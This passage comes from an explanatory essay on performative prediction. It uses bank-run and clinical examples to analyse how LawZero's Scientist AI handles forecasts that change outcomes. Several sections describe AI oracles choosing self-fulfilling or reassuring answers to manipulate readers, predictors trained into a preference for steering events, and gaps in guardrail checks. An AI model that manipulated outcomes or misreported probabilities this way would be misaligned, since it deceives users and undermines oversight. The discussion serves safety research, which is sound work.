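Training moves the forecast in whichever direction reduces the error. The first term pulls the forecast towards the true probability. The second exists only because the forecast changes the outcome. When r′ is positive, the second term pushes forecasts below 0.5 down and forecasts above 0.5 up, which makes the outcome more certain. If the forecast and the true probability after publication are both 0.3 and r′ is 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.2, so training would lower a forecast that was already correct. Blocking the signal means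 treating the forecast's effect on the outcome as a constant, which removes the second term. Ortega and colleagues use the same method, called a stop-gradient, on their model's sampled actions.

Blocking the signal doesn't determine which of several self-consistent forecasts is chosen, because the first term is zero at each of them. LawZero leaves that choice to the Scaffold, which has to follow explicit, audited criteria. To keep training consequence-invariant, LawZero also excludes the results of released answers from the training run that produced the Predictor.

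A Predictor that met the requirement would not automatically give the same answers as one trained with erasure. If asked about a run after a published alarm, it should answer 0.32, which includes the effect of the depositors' panic. To get 0.14, the user would have to ask about an intervention on what depositors read, and training would have to cover that kind of intervention too. The paper is theoretical and does not test the training methods it proposes.

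### Can data reveal what an answer does?

A predictor can learn the effect of an answer from records only if the records separate that effect from the circumstances that led to the answer, and often they don't. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that if a prediction is a fixed function of the inputs, data gathered while that function was in use can't determine the prediction's effect on outcomes.

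Suppose the forecaster issues an alarm for every weak bank and for no sound one. The record shows many runs at weak banks, which all had alarms, and few at sound banks, which had none. The alarms may have caused the extra runs, or the weak banks might have had them anyway. Both explanations fit the whole record, and collecting more weeks of data under the same policy would not help us tell which is right.

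This matters for LawZero because its Predictor is a fixed function of the query, with no memory of earlier queries. Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to include records of what followed earlier answers. If the inputs also fix the Scaffold's choice of what to release, those records will have this flaw.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang describe three situations in which the effect can be recovered:

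- The prediction includes some randomness, such as noise that a company adds to protect privacy. The data then contain different predictions for similar cases, and reveal the effect of any prediction that had a chance of appearing.
- The prediction is a more complicated function of the inputs than their direct effect on the outcome. If the direct effect is a straight line and the prediction is x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. If the prediction is x, nobody can tell the two effects apart.
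- The prediction jumps at a cut-off. If a bank with a risk score of 51 gets an alarm and one with 49 doesn't, a sharp difference between their run rates is probably due to the alarm.

The last two assume that the circumstances and the prediction have separate effects that add up. This assumption fails if an alarm frightens depositors more when the bank is weak. The cut-off then reveals the alarm's effect only for banks near it.

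The three researchers tested these results on census income data with simulated reactions to the predictions. They trained models on data from one predictor and tested them on data from a very different one. Some models received the earlier predictions as an extra input. This input increased errors on the new data when the prediction was a fixed function of the other inputs and none of the three helpful conditions held. Under each of the three conditions, it made the model robust to the change of predictor, while models without it made larger errors as the simulated reactions grew stronger.

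Randomness requires the fewest assumptions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also uses it to test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. The paper argues that data gathered under an existing model or human expert can't settle this, so it proposes replacing the expert's yes-or-no predictions with random ones, which don't depend on the case. To estimate how much data the test needs, the paper assumes that a prediction has the same effect in every case, which wouldn't be true for the bank.

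Random predictions can do harm. A random alarm at a sound bank would raise the bank's probability of a run from 0.05 to 0.2. Regulation can also rule them out. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which is not currently permitted. Erasure is milder because it randomises only whether people see a forecast and never gives them a false one. It can measure the average effect of publishing the usual forecast, but not the effect of a different one.

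LawZero's toy cases avoid the harm because no real bank is at stake, and developers could randomise the forecasts in them freely. The remark doesn't specify randomisation, but without some such variation the toy data could be ambiguous in the same way. The Predictor would then have to generalise from volunteers in a game to depositors with savings at risk. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of gap mathematically. In its worst case, the people in the sample act as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better on the sample than it is. The paper proves limits on how badly a model can generalise under such effects, and finds a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

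### Self-fulfilling answers that training never showed

A capable model could probably work out that self-fulfilling answers exist without seeing one in training. People have written about them for a century, and a model that understands how bank depositors behave can infer how they would react to a warning about their bank. LawZero's toy cases would teach the model directly that such answers exist. It is unclear whether the model would use this knowledge to choose its answers.

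Erasure somewhat discourages an oracle from choosing forecasts that would come true after publication. In the experiment with 26 companies, an oracle that chose this way would answer 10.5 when the profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast. If that forecast were erased, the oracle would receive a penalty of about 20. Training with erasure therefore discourages such forecasts wherever the two answers differ, while training on history alone does not.

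But only erased answers shape the system's training. A published answer earns zero reward whatever it contains, so a system that could tell in advance which answers people would read could manipulate those readers without losing reward. The design works only if the system can't predict, when it answers, whether its answer will be erased. It also assumes that the system has no goals beyond the current question. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system with longer-term goals might still have an incentive to influence the world, for example to get easier questions later. They add that searching for an approximately self-consistent forecast raises the same problem as finding an exact one.

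Training on do-queries provides a different protection. The Predictor learns what each possible answer would cause, which is what a manipulator would need to know, but no learning signal favours one outcome over another. Whether that is enough depends on how a highly capable network generalises, which neither the stop-gradient nor the proof about expert actions settles.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this on a capable model. Hudson's 2025 experiments come closest, but their training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a reader's choice. A direct test could extend the 26-company test. Researchers would train a language model on erased forecasts for companies whose profits don't respond to forecasts, then describe to it in plain words a company whose profits do, and ask for a forecast. An answer near 6 would suggest the training had carried over to the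 new case, and an answer near 10.5 would mean the model had found the self-fulfilling forecast by itself.

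## Is an answer about an unaffected world any use to the person who reads it?

Suppose the training works, and the predictor reports the probability of a run as if nobody would ever read its answer. Heitzig, whose 2026 paper gave the startup example, objects that once the person who asked reads the answer, they have a probability for the wrong world. A no-effect answer assumes "I never learn this answer", and anyone who has read it knows that this is false.

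The bank example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the forecaster now publishes a probability p instead of just deciding whether to issue an alarm, and depositors react in proportion, so that the probability of a run becomes 0.14 + 0.5p. The no-effect answer is 0.14, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.21, which is 50% higher than the forecast. Publishing 0.21 would also be wrong, because depositors would react to the higher figure and raise the probability to 0.245.

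The objection applies when the readers are numerous or powerful enough to change the outcome. But if one depositor with a small account buys the forecast privately, her reading it makes almost no difference to the bank, so the figure of 0.14 is right for her even though its premise is false.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The obvious alternative is to publish a self-consistent forecast. For the bank this means solving p = 0.14 + 0.5p, which gives 0.28. Definition 3.41 in LawZero's safety paper states the same condition in general form:

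q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

The right-hand side is the probability of y if the Scaffold releases q. This is one of the do-queries that LawZero wants the Predictor to learn. Bengio and colleagues note that the condition may have several solutions or none.

The number of solutions depends on the response function, which gives the true probability that follows each possible forecast. Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that at least one solution exists if this function is continuous. Simon was thinking of election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical one. The curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals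 the resulting probability.

There is exactly one solution if people react weakly enough. For a single forecast scored by squared error, this means that any change in the forecast must produce a smaller change in the outcome. The bank meets this condition because raising the forecast by 0.10 raises the probability of a run by only 0.05. A forecaster who starts at 0.14 and keeps correcting the published figure to match the results gets 0.21, 0.245, 0.2625 and so on, halving the distance to the solution, 0.28, each time.

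A stronger reaction can produce several solutions. In Heitzig's startup example, announcing a probability between 0.1 and 0.8 makes the true probability lower than announced, while announcing one between 0.8 and 0.9 makes it higher. Repeated correction therefore ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.8, and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.8.

There may be no solution if the reaction jumps. Suppose the central bank lends whenever the published figure is 0.25 or more, and the loan cuts the probability of a run to 0.05. Every forecast below 0.25 is too low, because 0.14 + 0.5p is greater than p, and every forecast from 0.25 upwards is too high. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold can release a number that nearly satisfies the condition. To two decimal places, the closest is 0.24, which leads to a 0.26 probability of a run. But releasing 0.25 would trigger the loan and make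 a run about five times less likely, so the most nearly correct forecast can be a bad one to publish.

### Why not publish the most reassuring number?

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, publishing a different number may have a better effect. If the forecaster publishes 0 instead of 0.28, the probability of a run falls from 0.28 to 0.14. The expected squared error also falls, from about 0.20 to 0.14, because rarer runs are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data its own release produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data its own release produces. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would publish 0, even though it had good reason to think that figure was false.

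Some researchers have suggested choosing predictions for their social benefits. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, reply that this works only while readers take the predictions at face value. In their invented example, modellers want more unemployed women in Graz to receive job training. Caseworkers reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the modellers label more women as moderate risk. The caseworkers eventually notice the change, suspect that the labels understate the risk, and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more likely to be men. Depositors would also stop relying on the forecast if they found out that the forecaster always publishes 0, and 0.14 + 0.5p would no longer describe their behaviour.

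### Heitzig's range of answers

Heitzig tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. To find the right set, the oracle needs a reaction function, which gives the true probability of the outcome after people learn any given set. The empty set stands for a refusal to answer, so the reaction function gives the baseline probability for it, which is 0.4 for the startup.

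A set qualifies if its members are exactly the true probabilities that could result from announcing any one of its subsets, including the empty set and the full set. Announcing a qualifying set therefore always leads to a true probability inside it.

Adding members to a set can add results but never removes any. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that an operation with this property has a smallest qualifying set, called its least fixed point, which Heitzig's oracle reports. The rule is fixed in advance, so the oracle has nothing to choose. If people's reactions don't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

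For the startup, the calculation begins with the empty set, which yields 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together leads to 0.27, and later steps produce values as low as 0.1. The final set contains everything from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points, including 0.31 and 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the calculation starts from a baseline below 0.8 and never gets past that threshold.

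Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest qualifying set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent value. For the startup, this is the range from 0.10 to 0.90. If the oracle announces that range, the true probability of success is about 0.41.

The method is simpler if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges. If raising a forecast never lowers the outcome's probability, the response is continuous, and a published range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual figures, the answer runs from the baseline, which is the no-effect answer, to the self-consistent value reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the bank, this range is 0.14 to 0.28. If depositors react to its midpoint, 0.21, the true probability is 0.245, which is inside the range.

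Heitzig acknowledges several limits. Someone still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. The smallest set can be fragmented, as it is for the startup, and it can miss self-consistent values far from the baseline. The even-handed set avoids this by being wider, but a founder who hears "between 10 and 90 per cent" learns little about her chances. The method also requires knowing how people would react to sets the oracle has never announced, although only their reaction to the announced set can be observed. Finally, LawZero's Scaffold releases a single number rather than a set.

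Much also depends on the baseline. If investors took silence as a good sign and the baseline were 0.85, the range would run up to 0.9 instead of down to 0.1. An oracle that cannot choose its answer could still greatly affect the founder if somebody else controls how people interpret its silence.

### The case for a baseline

Someone deciding whether to act often wants to know what will happen if they don't. The wrong-world objection assumes instead that the reader wants to know what will actually happen. A doctor considering a cholesterol drug for a patient needs to know the patient's risk of a heart attack without it. If the patient takes the drug and stays well, that doesn't make the estimate wrong. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, therefore argue that predictions meant to guide treatment should give the risk under each option, including no treatment.

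Zezulka and Genin use a case from Pittsburgh to argue that self-consistent forecasts can be worse than useless. Researchers there built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In the records, patients with asthma had a lower risk than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had sent them home because the models predicted low risk, more of them would have died.

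A forecaster who wants to be right after doctors have read the forecast can't give asthmatic patients a low risk, because doctors would send them home and more would die. A high risk would also be wrong, because doctors would give them intensive care and most would survive. In an invented example, suppose an asthmatic patient dies with probability 0.25 at home and 0.05 in intensive care, and that doctors who read a forecast risk of p admit the patient to intensive care with probability 5p, reaching certainty at p = 0.2. Up to that point, the probability of death is 0.25 − p, so the forecast is right only at p = 0.125. Doctors then send 37.5 per cent of these patients home. The forecast is accurate, but two and a half times as many patients die as would if doctors admitted them all.

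Zezulka and Genin would instead give the doctor both risks, 0.25 at home and 0.05 in intensive care. They use the statisticians' notation of potential outcomes, in which Y⁰ is what happens without the treatment and Y¹ is what happens with it. The actual outcome is

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

where D is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not. To predict Y, a forecaster has to guess D, which is the decision the doctor is trying to make. The sentence "this patient is low risk" can then mean "whatever you do" or "if you proceed as usual". In the pneumonia case the records support only the second reading, and a doctor who assumes the first will send the wrong patients home.

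Public employment services face a similar problem when caseworkers use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on a training programme. Some officials want to give the places to people at moderate risk because they think high-risk people won't benefit, while others want to help those at highest risk. In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. Part of their forecast risk therefore came from earlier decisions to deny them training. Giving them priority reduced the gap between men and women without raising average long-term unemployment. Officials could not have learned this from a risk score alone, because it doesn't measure how much training would help. If they had both the risk and the expected benefit for each worker, officials who disagree about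 whom to help could at least compare the effects of their policies.

### An unread forecast is not an untreated patient

The medical argument supports answering a hypothetical question, but not quite the no-effect query. If nobody reads the forecast, doctors treat patients as usual. Asthmatic patients usually go to intensive care, so the no-effect answer for them is 0.05, the same low figure that would lead doctors to send them home. To get 0.25, the user has to suppose that the patient goes untreated, which means intervening on the doctor's action rather than on the forecast.

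The same gap can appear at the bank. Suppose the central bank ordinarily lends to every weak bank on the basis of its own inspections, and the loan cuts the probability of a run from 0.5 to 0.25. The no-effect answer for a weak bank is then 0.25, and a central banker who takes this as the risk without a loan will underestimate that risk by half. The figure of 0.14 for the bank as a whole is the risk without a loan only if the central bank wouldn't have lent anyway.

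*From algorithms to action* points out that medical prediction models generally assume doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. One example is QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that its developers ignored statins that patients began taking during the study. Some patients may appear to be at low risk because similar people in the study later started treatment.

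Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve this, because it conditions on the absence of treatment instead of intervening to remove it. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate the difference with PREDICT, a model fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the entry for medication lowers the figure to 8 per cent. Doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so people who don't take it tend to be healthier to begin with. The lower figure is therefore very unlikely to mean that she should stop taking the drug.

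Hospitals could also withhold a model's scores for some patients, much as erasure hides some of an oracle's answers. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss this as a way to update a model without using data that its own predictions have altered. A model updated on such data may underestimate the risk for patients whom doctors treated because of an earlier high score. The patients without scores still receive usual care, so their outcomes give the no-effect answer, not the risk without treatment. The practice also raises questions about consent and about whether doctors can withhold a score they believe would help.

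Researchers need a randomised trial or a causal model to estimate the risk under each option. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses a causal model for preventive treatments, with the records of 4 million people in Britain. Its most accurate model had an average calibration error of about 0.1 percentage points, which measures how closely the predicted risks match observed ones. But the estimates for treatments that patients didn't receive also depend on a causal structure that the researchers assume they know.

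A medical forecast can be useful without guiding treatment. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that it is an overstatement to call models without causal assumptions useless at best and harmful at worst. Such models aim to estimate how likely an outcome is for a patient with given characteristics, and they don't need to identify its causes. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept this use for planning care and preparing patients for what is likely to happen. To estimate how many beds it will need, a hospital needs to know the risk under the care its patients will actually get.

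### When a correct forecast hides the harm

Comparing forecasts with outcomes after a model's release doesn't show whether the forecasts helped. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a model that forecasts a high chance of death, after which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, confirming the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that follow their release never count against them. Zezulka and Genin point out that when a forecast of low risk is wrong, unexpected deaths at least alert doctors to the error, while a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk produces no such warning.

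*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent, and the model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive the treatment, and the hospital won't find out if the technology improves enough to help them.

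Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can even appear to improve. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who benefit. They die sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups and makes it easier for the model to distinguish patients who will survive from those who won't.

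Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients it gives a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. If the model was calibrated before the change, it stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment decision stayed the same or the treatment has no effect. In either case, the model has made no difference to anyone's health. Their proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, but the same conflict arises in the bank example. Because depositors react to the forecast, the calibrated forecast is 0.14 if nobody reads it and 0.28 if everybody does.

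Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, adds that a forecast can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. For example, a patient may die because doctors acted on a forecast of death, even though the patient would have died anyway. Mertens argues that such cases matter morally too. They also make the records harder to interpret, because this death looks the same in them as the death of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

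### Which answer suits which decision?

Giving the risk for each action works best when the forecast affects only which action the reader takes. Zezulka and Genin state this assumption and describe two ways it could fail. Doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent and give worse care, and a patient who overhears an alarming forecast might respond less well to treatment. They consider both unlikely if the people who read the forecasts don't administer the treatment and are careful about whom they tell.

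A public bank forecast fails this condition, because depositors read it too. Suppose a loan halves the probability of a run, whatever the depositors have read. If only the central bank sees the forecasts, the risk is 0.14 without a loan and 0.07 with one. Suppose instead that the central bank announces its decision and the forecaster publishes the risk under that decision. Without a loan, the self-consistent forecast is 0.28. With a loan, the probability of a run after a forecast p is 0.07 + 0.25p, so the self-consistent forecast is about 0.09. The loan therefore reduces the risk by 0.07 if the forecast is private and by about 0.19 if it is public. A central bank that used the private figures for a public forecast would greatly underestimate the benefit of lending.

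| Decision | Answer needed | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| One small depositor reads privately and decides whether to withdraw | The no-effect answer | 0.14 |
| A depositor reads the published forecast and decides whether to withdraw | The self-consistent answer | 0.28 |
| The central bank reads privately and decides whether to lend | The risk without and with a loan | 0.14 and 0.07 |
| The central bank decides whether to lend, and depositors will read the forecast | The self-consistent answer without and with a loan | 0.28 and about 0.09 |
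| A regulator decides whether to publish | The no-effect answer and the self-consistent answer | 0.14 and 0.28 |

Unless a loan is mentioned, the figures are for the case where the central bank doesn't lend. The regulator needs two numbers because the difference between them, 0.14, is the extra risk that publication creates.

Sometimes the person asking doesn't know how far the answer will spread. If only half the depositors read the forecast, and its effect halves too, the self-consistent answer is 0.14 / 0.75, or about 0.19. As the share of depositors who read it rises from none to all, this answer rises from 0.14 to 0.28, the range Heitzig's method would give.

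## Which operation does a Scientist AI need?

In 2025, the Scientist AI's designers suggested having the Predictor assume that its output affects nothing. By 2026, they wanted it to assume instead that the Scaffold releases a particular number and that people react to it as they normally would. Each assumption suits some questions, and many questions need neither. But no query can make up for training that rewards the Predictor for steering events.

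### What the 2025 paper proposed

Bengio and colleagues (2025, section 3.7.4) propose asking how likely a future event is if the AI's output has no influence on reality. They call such queries counterfactual and require only that the imagined situation be internally consistent. A second instance of the system then judges whether showing people the answer might cause harm, but it does not change the answer.

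The paper deliberately contains no equations, so readers must infer from the wording whether "no influence" means conditioning or intervening. Several passages suggest conditioning. The system takes a question X and an answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given the conditions in X. Users are supposed to state in X that the AI is cut off from its environment. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the probability is undefined if the scenario contradicts the training data, as happens when conditioning on an event of probability zero.

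Other passages fit intervening better. The authors want to query the system about scenarios that need not match the real world, and say its causal models make this possible. When the system designs experiments, they suggest treating its computations as external to the hypothetical world, which sounds like cutting arrows in a causal graph.

The Scientist AI proposal therefore describes conditioning, but its purpose calls for an intervention. If the regulator withholds forecasts mostly for weak banks, following the text literally gives a 0.371 probability of a run, while removing only the forecast's influence gives 0.14. The two probabilities are equal if X describes a sandbox unrelated to the bank's condition.

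Internal consistency isn't enough for conditioning either. "Nobody read last Monday's alarm" contains no contradiction, but its probability is zero if the data show that depositors read it. An intervention in a causal model can still handle this supposition.

As another safeguard, Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions whose premise is extremely improbable, especially if harm could result, because a capable AI might exploit them as loopholes. But people almost always read a famous forecaster's answers, which makes the premise of a no-effect query improbable. The safeguard could therefore reject useful no-effect queries when the forecaster has the most influence.

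The second instance has to assume the opposite, that people read the answer. So even the 2025 design needed some queries that keep the answer's effect.

### The change in 2026

LawZero's overview, dated March 2026, moves the effect into the main query. Fornasiere and colleagues say that during training they would ask only how probable an event would be if the system were to output q, for different values of q. They add that the system may actually give a different answer. The supposition is therefore an intervention, since the system shouldn't treat q as evidence of what it knows about the bank.

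Fornasiere and colleagues credit Armstrong and O'Rorke's work on oracles, but that oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer, while the Scientist AI predicts what happens if people do. For the bank whose probability of a run is 0.14 + 0.5p after a published forecast p, the Scientist AI would predict a probability of 0.28 if the forecast were 0.28 and 0.39 if it were 0.5. Choosing which forecast to publish is a separate step. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

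If several forecasts would each come true if issued, they say one can choose among them without considering the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that is least committal about the future. In Heitzig's startup example, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, this would presumably be 0.8, which leaves the most uncertainty but is also the unstable forecast.

In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues keep the intervention, now written do(Q̃ = q), but allow the choice of q to depend on consequences. Under their Requirement 5.19, the Scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria, which can include accuracy on fixed data, how closely a forecast satisfies the self-consistency condition, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. The Scaffold can therefore choose the self-consistent forecast that is least likely to lead to a harm the designers have specified.

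If the specified harm were the startup's failure, the Scaffold would announce 0.9. If the harm had nothing to do with startups, this criterion wouldn't separate the three forecasts. The consistency criterion wouldn't either, since all three satisfy it exactly. The designers would then need another rule.

A Scaffold that applies the harm criterion chooses between futures by design. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people can inspect the Scaffold's code, whereas a preference inside a neural network could stay hidden. They leave open the difficult question of what counts as harm, but argue that the definition needn't be perfect because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis, not what the Predictor learns to treat as true. Auditors can check that the Scaffold picks the forecast with the lowest estimated harm, but the choice will still be wrong if the Predictor's estimates are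 wrong.

Bengio and colleagues expect the new approach's self-consistent forecasts to be more accurate, because they take their own effect into account. Each do-query also has a single correct answer, even when several forecasts would come true. In 2025 the no-effect assumption was supposed to prevent the Predictor from choosing between self-fulfilling answers. In 2026 the Predictor reports what would follow each answer, and the Scaffold chooses between them.

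### Matching the operation to the question

| Question | What to suppose about the answer | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| What is true regardless of any forecast? | Nothing | The bank is weak: 0.2 |
| What would happen if nobody read the forecast? | Intervene on what people read | A run: 0.14 |
| What does a missing forecast reveal? | Condition on its being missing | A run: 0.371 |
| What should a published forecast say? | Set the answer and keep its effect | A run: 0.28 |
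| Is it safe to release this forecast? | Compare releasing it with withholding it | A run: 0.20 against 0.14 |

The last figure comes from a new example, explained below.

A compound's melting point and last year's rainfall don't depend on what the Scaffold releases. For such questions, adding an assumption about the answer can't help and may distort the estimate. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure produces a toxin, and tells the Predictor to assume that the Scaffold will withhold the answer. If the Guardrail withholds answers more often when procedures work, conditioning on this assumption raises the estimated probability that this one works, while intervening leaves it unchanged.

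A baseline forecast requires an intervention on the message that people read. The 2026 paper defines interventions only on released answers, so the nearest equivalent is to set the answer to "noprediction". As the emergency-loan example showed, this gives the right baseline only if refusing to predict has no effect of its own.

If a forecast will be published, asking for the probability of a run without any supposition requires the Predictor to predict what the Scaffold will publish. If the mean of that prediction were 0.5, the Predictor would put the probability of a run at 0.39. Publishing 0.39 would lead to a run with probability 0.335, so the forecast would be wrong. Setting the answer to each possible q removes the need to predict what will be published.

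The 2026 paper isn't fully consistent on this point. When Bengio and colleagues define the Guardrail's harm check, they say the Scaffold picks a forecast that is at least roughly self-consistent. But their next definition, which covers what the system releases after the check, uses the Predictor's ordinary answer, Q(y | x). These two answers can differ whenever publishing the answer affects the outcome.

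The Guardrail check is the clearest case for intervening, because conditioning can reverse its result. Suppose reading this week's forecast raises the probability of a run from 0.5 to 0.6 at a weak bank, and from 0.05 to 0.10 at a sound one. Suppose also that the Guardrail, like the regulator, has withheld 10 per cent of past forecasts for weak banks and 1 per cent for sound ones. Over 10,000 weeks, there would be 1,872 runs in the 9,720 weeks with a published forecast, a rate of 0.193, and 104 runs in the 280 weeks without one, a rate of 0.371. Conditioning therefore makes publishing look safer than withholding, even though publishing raises the risk of a run at both kinds of bank.

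Intervening gives a run probability of 0.20 if the Scaffold publishes the forecast and 0.14 if it doesn't, so publication raises the log-odds of a run by about 0.43. If the threshold for that increase is 0.4, a Guardrail that used the interventional figures would withhold the forecast, while one that used the conditional figures would release it. The conditional figures are misleading because the Guardrail's past caution made withheld forecasts more common for weak banks.

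This check considers one answer at a time and leaves the release rule for all other queries unchanged, so many small effects can add up. If each of 50 forecasts raised the log-odds of a run by 0.05, and these effects were additive, the probability of a run would rise from 0.14 to about 0.66, although no single forecast would come near the threshold. To address this, Bengio and colleagues set a second limit for the whole deployment, measured against a policy of withholding every answer. They leave open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

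They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If a refusal frightened depositors, silence would be riskier, and releasing an alarming forecast would look safer by comparison. They say such cases need separate analysis.

### The case for plain conditioning

A Predictor that only conditions needs fewer assumptions than one that intervenes. It gives 0.371 whether weak banks cause missing forecasts or missing forecasts weaken banks. The interventional figure is 0.14 in the first case and 0.371 in the second.

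A Bayesian Predictor that gave the two causal graphs equal probability would report an interventional figure of about 0.26. More weeks of the same data wouldn't change this, so the answer would depend on the prior probability it gave each graph. Dates can help decide between the graphs, since Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which a later event causes an earlier one.

Conditioning also fits LawZero's existing mathematics, which doesn't yet cover do-queries. The Scaffold is ordinary code, so developers could record everything it uses to decide what to release. If they included those inputs in the context, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, as they did with the regulator's inspection report.

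But the same inputs may completely determine the decision. If the Scaffold is certain to withhold an answer in a given context, the probability of release is zero, so the Predictor can't condition on it, even though the Guardrail still has to compare releasing the answer with withholding it.

Developers could withhold some harmless answers at random to learn what happens without them. They can't use the same method to learn what happens after a dangerous answer is released, because they would have to release some. For those answers, the Guardrail needs a causal model. So plain conditioning can work for facts and for baseline forecasts based on random withholding, but not for the safety check on answers that the Scaffold never releases.

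### Why the query can't remove an incentive to steer

As Rubi and Johannes argued, asking about a world where nobody reads the answer doesn't ensure an honest answer. If training had given the Predictor a preference for bank runs, it could answer a no-effect query with 0.5 instead of 0.14 to frighten real depositors.

A predictor without such a preference can safely answer questions about its own influence. It can report that publishing 0.5 would lead to a run with probability 0.39, without favouring that outcome. The incentive depends on how developers train and select the predictor.

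This is the purpose of consequence-invariance. Under Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 paper, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on what its released answers bring about, or on what anyone predicts or hopes they will bring about. The rule covers the training objective, each update to the network, and the choice between checkpoints (versions saved during training).

The rule for checkpoints matters even if nothing else in training rewards influence. Suppose one checkpoint publishes the self-consistent forecast for the bank, and another always publishes 0. The second has a lower expected error because publishing 0 makes runs rarer. If developers published forecasts from both for a while and kept the checkpoint with the lower error, they would select the dishonest one, even though they wanted only accuracy.

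Developers can still teach the Predictor about consequences under this requirement. They can penalise it for wrongly predicting the effect of an alarm, but not for the run that the alarm causes.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a stronger, mathematical version. It builds on the idea that a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after any relabelling of possible futures that preserves the past and all the prior probabilities. The Bayesian posterior passes this test, and so does a predictor that always answers 0.5, so the test doesn't measure accuracy.

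In their example, a marker moves one step left or right on a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast, provided the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong.

Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged in this example. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts a step to the right with probability 0.6 at position 3 must therefore forecast one with probability 0.4 at position −3. At position 0 it must forecast 0.5. It therefore can't move the marker towards position 5 from every position left of 5, because that would require forecasts above 0.5 at −3, 0 and 3.

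The rule doesn't prevent the predictor from steering towards 0, which stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. It could forecast 0.4 at position 3 and 0.6 at −3, always pushing the marker back to the middle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's query language can express, which they haven't analysed.

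Their formal requirement applies to the training process, because even a well-trained Predictor may make lopsided errors. They admit that the requirement is difficult to check from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 still needs work.

### Can the Predictor stay non-agentic?

LawZero describes agency as combining intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions available to a system). The Predictor is supposed to have intelligence without goals, and its only available action is to return a probability. Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections to the claim that it would stay that way.

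Stephen Omohundro and Stuart Russell have argued that capable systems with lasting goals tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because this helps with almost any goal. Accurate prediction could be such a goal, since a system could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and that training never rewards it for making its forecasts come true. This removes one reason training might produce a system that steers events, but such a system could still arise by accident.

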